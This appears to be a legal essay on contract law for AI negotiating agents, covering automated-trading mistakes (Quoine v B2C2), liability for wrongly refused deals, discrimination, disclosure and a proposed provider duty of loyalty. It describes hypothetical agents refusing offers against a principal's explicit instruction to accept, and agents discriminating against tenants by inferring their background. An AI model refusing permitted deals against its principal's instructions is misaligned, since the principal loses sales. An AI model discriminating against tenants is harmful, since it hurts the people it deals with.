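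Businesses can agree on different rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers several versions. It is a working draft from May for the European Law Institute (ELI), which has not yet approved it. One version defines an unexpected outcome as any action that departs from the settings the user chose. Combined with the draft's term on responsibility, this definition would release a seller with a $60 floor from the $55 sale, even though the buyer could not have known about the floor.

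This moves the risk from the seller to the buyer, who can no longer be sure that an acceptance is final. The seller could also lie about his floor afterwards unless someone had recorded it. Another version requires prompt notice and lets the user choose whether to keep an unexpected deal. If another buyer offers $70 one hour after the $55 sale, the seller can cancel, and otherwise he can let the sale stand. A short deadline for giving notice would limit this advantage.

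### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known court decision on mistakes in automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's program then offered ether at a fallback price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was automatically buying ether to repay some customers' loans, bought at that price. Quoine reversed the trades after discovering them, and B2C2 sued.

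According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges ruled for B2C2, holding Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Quoine had argued unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract when one side is mistaken and the other knows it. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority applied the ordinary doctrine but looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could do only what its programmer had told it to.

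WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that unilateral mistake requires the programmer to have known, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and to have acted to take advantage of that. The Court of Appeal considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract formed, whereas the trial court had considered only the time of programming. B2C2's programmer did not have this knowledge. Asia Law Network adds that the mistake concerned how the platform worked rather than the terms of the trades, and that Quoine was responsible for blocking trades at such extreme prices. The decision therefore gives firms a strong reason to put price limits in their code.

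The test is harder to apply to LLMs. *Quoine* concerned a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the doctrine for non-deterministic systems that run without human supervision. With an LLM, nobody writes the particular offer in advance, and the relevant knowledge could belong to the model's developer, the company that built the agent or the user who wrote the prompt.

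If a buyer tells her agent to offer $1 for every bicycle in case a seller's agent malfunctions, her prompt would still make it easy to prove that she knew of the mistake. This would be much harder to prove if she asked only for a good price and her agent happened to offer $1. It might then matter whether she saw the offer before the seller's agent accepted it.

### Who pays for a deal the agent refused

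These rules mostly help people get out of deals. The examples in UNCITRAL's guide to Article 8 concern a party who denies that a contract exists, disputes one of its terms or defends a claim for breach. If the seller's agent wrongly rejects the buyer's offer of $64, a court could at most treat the rejection as if it had never happened. The offer might then still be open, but the buyer could usually withdraw it before the seller accepted.

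The seller normally has no claim against the buyer either, because she did nothing wrong. Some countries make a party that breaks off talks in bad faith compensate the other side, but that rule protects the buyer and gives the seller no remedy for what his own agent did. He would have to claim against whoever supplied the agent, and UNCITRAL leaves such claims to other law.

His chances depend on his instructions and on what he can prove:

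- If he told the agent to accept anything above $62 and it refused $64, it broke a clear instruction. If he then sells to the repair shop for $60, he has lost $4.
- If he left the decision to the agent and it held out for $72, the supplier can argue that this was a sensible strategic refusal, even though it failed.
- If the agent quit before the buyer made an offer, he has to show what she would have paid. A court that put the chance of a sale at $70 at 50% might award him $5, if its law compensates people for lost chances.

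The company that sold the user the agent is the most likely defendant, because the user has a contract with it. But that contract may exclude lost profits or limit compensation to the fee the user paid. The developer of the underlying model often has no contract with the user, and product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property. A marketplace could be liable to the user if it promised to deliver offers and lost one.

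A business that uses an agent to bargain for its customers will find it harder to avoid liability. Because it agreed to bargain for them, it generally has to do so with reasonable care, whether a person or software does the work. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone from the legal consequences of breaking a rule, and UNCITRAL intends this to cover failing to perform a contract. A firm that bargains only for itself bears its own losses unless its supplier has agreed to share them.

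Consumers may eventually get clearer rules. In 2025 the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. As Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner explain, these are much broader than UNCITRAL's Model Law because they cover both the contracts an assistant makes and the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant. A claim for a wrongly refused deal would naturally fall under the contract for the assistant. But the rules are a proposal to legislators, and even if they became law, few people would sue over $4. It would be more useful to give consumers a fixed payment whenever the agent's log shows that it ignored an instruction to accept.

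### When the law limits a refusal

A seller can usually refuse an offer for any reason or none, but discrimination law is an exception. American fair housing law, for instance, bars most landlords from refusing to negotiate a rental because of someone's race, religion or sex. Under the principle in Article 10, a landlord couldn't defend such a refusal by blaming an agent.

An agent could discriminate even if its instructions never mention race, for example by guessing a tenant's background from a name or writing style and then holding out for a higher rent. The tenant would see only a refusal, but a landlord could test for such discrimination by sending the agent identical offers under different names. Rejecting every offer below $1,400 is generally lawful, although American courts have allowed housing claims over policies that disproportionately harm one group without good reason.

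Disclosure rules come from several sources. Article 9 of the Model Law leaves existing disclosure duties in place and adds none. UNCITRAL's delegates discussed disclosing who is using the system, that a person is dealing with software, and logs of what the system did. The EU's AI Act generally requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. California forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale. Disclosure can also affect the price, since people have offered less to players labelled AI.

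A buyer who is told that an agent is software still doesn't learn why it refused her. Sellers rarely have to give reasons, although American lenders must explain why they turned down an application for credit. EU data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and often entitles people to a human review. Refusing someone a flat might have such an effect, but refusing an offer for a used bicycle almost certainly wouldn't.

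Competition law matters when many sellers use the same agent. Ten bicycle dealers who agree to refuse anything below $75 are fixing prices. In 2024 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission argued in court that competitors can't avoid the ban on price fixing by leaving their prices to a shared algorithm. If each dealer bought the same agent independently and it happened to refuse anything below $75 for all of them, an agreement would be much harder to prove.

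### Should providers owe a duty of loyalty?

Human agents generally owe their principals a duty of loyalty, and must put the principal's interests ahead of their own when acting for them. UNCITRAL and most lawyers regard software as a tool without legal personality, so it can't owe this duty. Legislators could place the duty on the company that provides the software.

The best argument for this is that a provider's interests can conflict with its user's in ways the user can't see. Suppose a provider takes 5% of every sale. The bicycle seller can accept $64 now or hold out for a two-thirds chance of $72. The provider earns $3.20 if the agent accepts and $2.40 on average if it holds out. After the commission, the seller gains $0.80 by accepting and $5.60 on average by holding out. The provider therefore has a reason to make its agents accept too early, and the seller would see only a quick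 sale. A provider that charged by the hour would have the opposite incentive and might let its agents refuse deals for too long.

One objection to a strict duty of loyalty is that it could prevent a provider from serving both sides, even when both are happy with the arrangement. Eidenmüller describes a 2023 demonstration in which Luminance, a British company, had its model negotiate a confidentiality agreement with itself on behalf of two parties. Human agents can often act for both sides if both give informed consent, and the same exception could apply to software.

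A broad duty would also be hard to enforce, because a disloyal refusal looks like an honest misjudgement. It might even make agents worse, because people notice when a deal falls through but rarely notice paying $3 too much, so a provider that feared lawsuits would have reason to make its agents accept offers more readily. The cost of insurance could also raise prices for people who can't afford other help with bargaining.

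A duty of loyalty wouldn't make agents equally capable, either. Eidenmüller expects large businesses to win most automated negotiations because they have more data, more specialists and enough contracts to justify the investment. A tenant's loyal agent could still lose to a landlord's better one. Loyalty to the principal also doesn't protect the other side, so the duty would have to exclude lies and other unlawful tactics.

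A narrower duty seems easier to defend. It could require providers to disclose how they earn money from a deal, follow explicit instructions to accept or refuse, and keep a record of refused offers that the principal can inspect. A court could check each requirement without deciding what the best price would have been. The record would also let the bicycle seller find out that someone offered $64, which he currently has no way to do.
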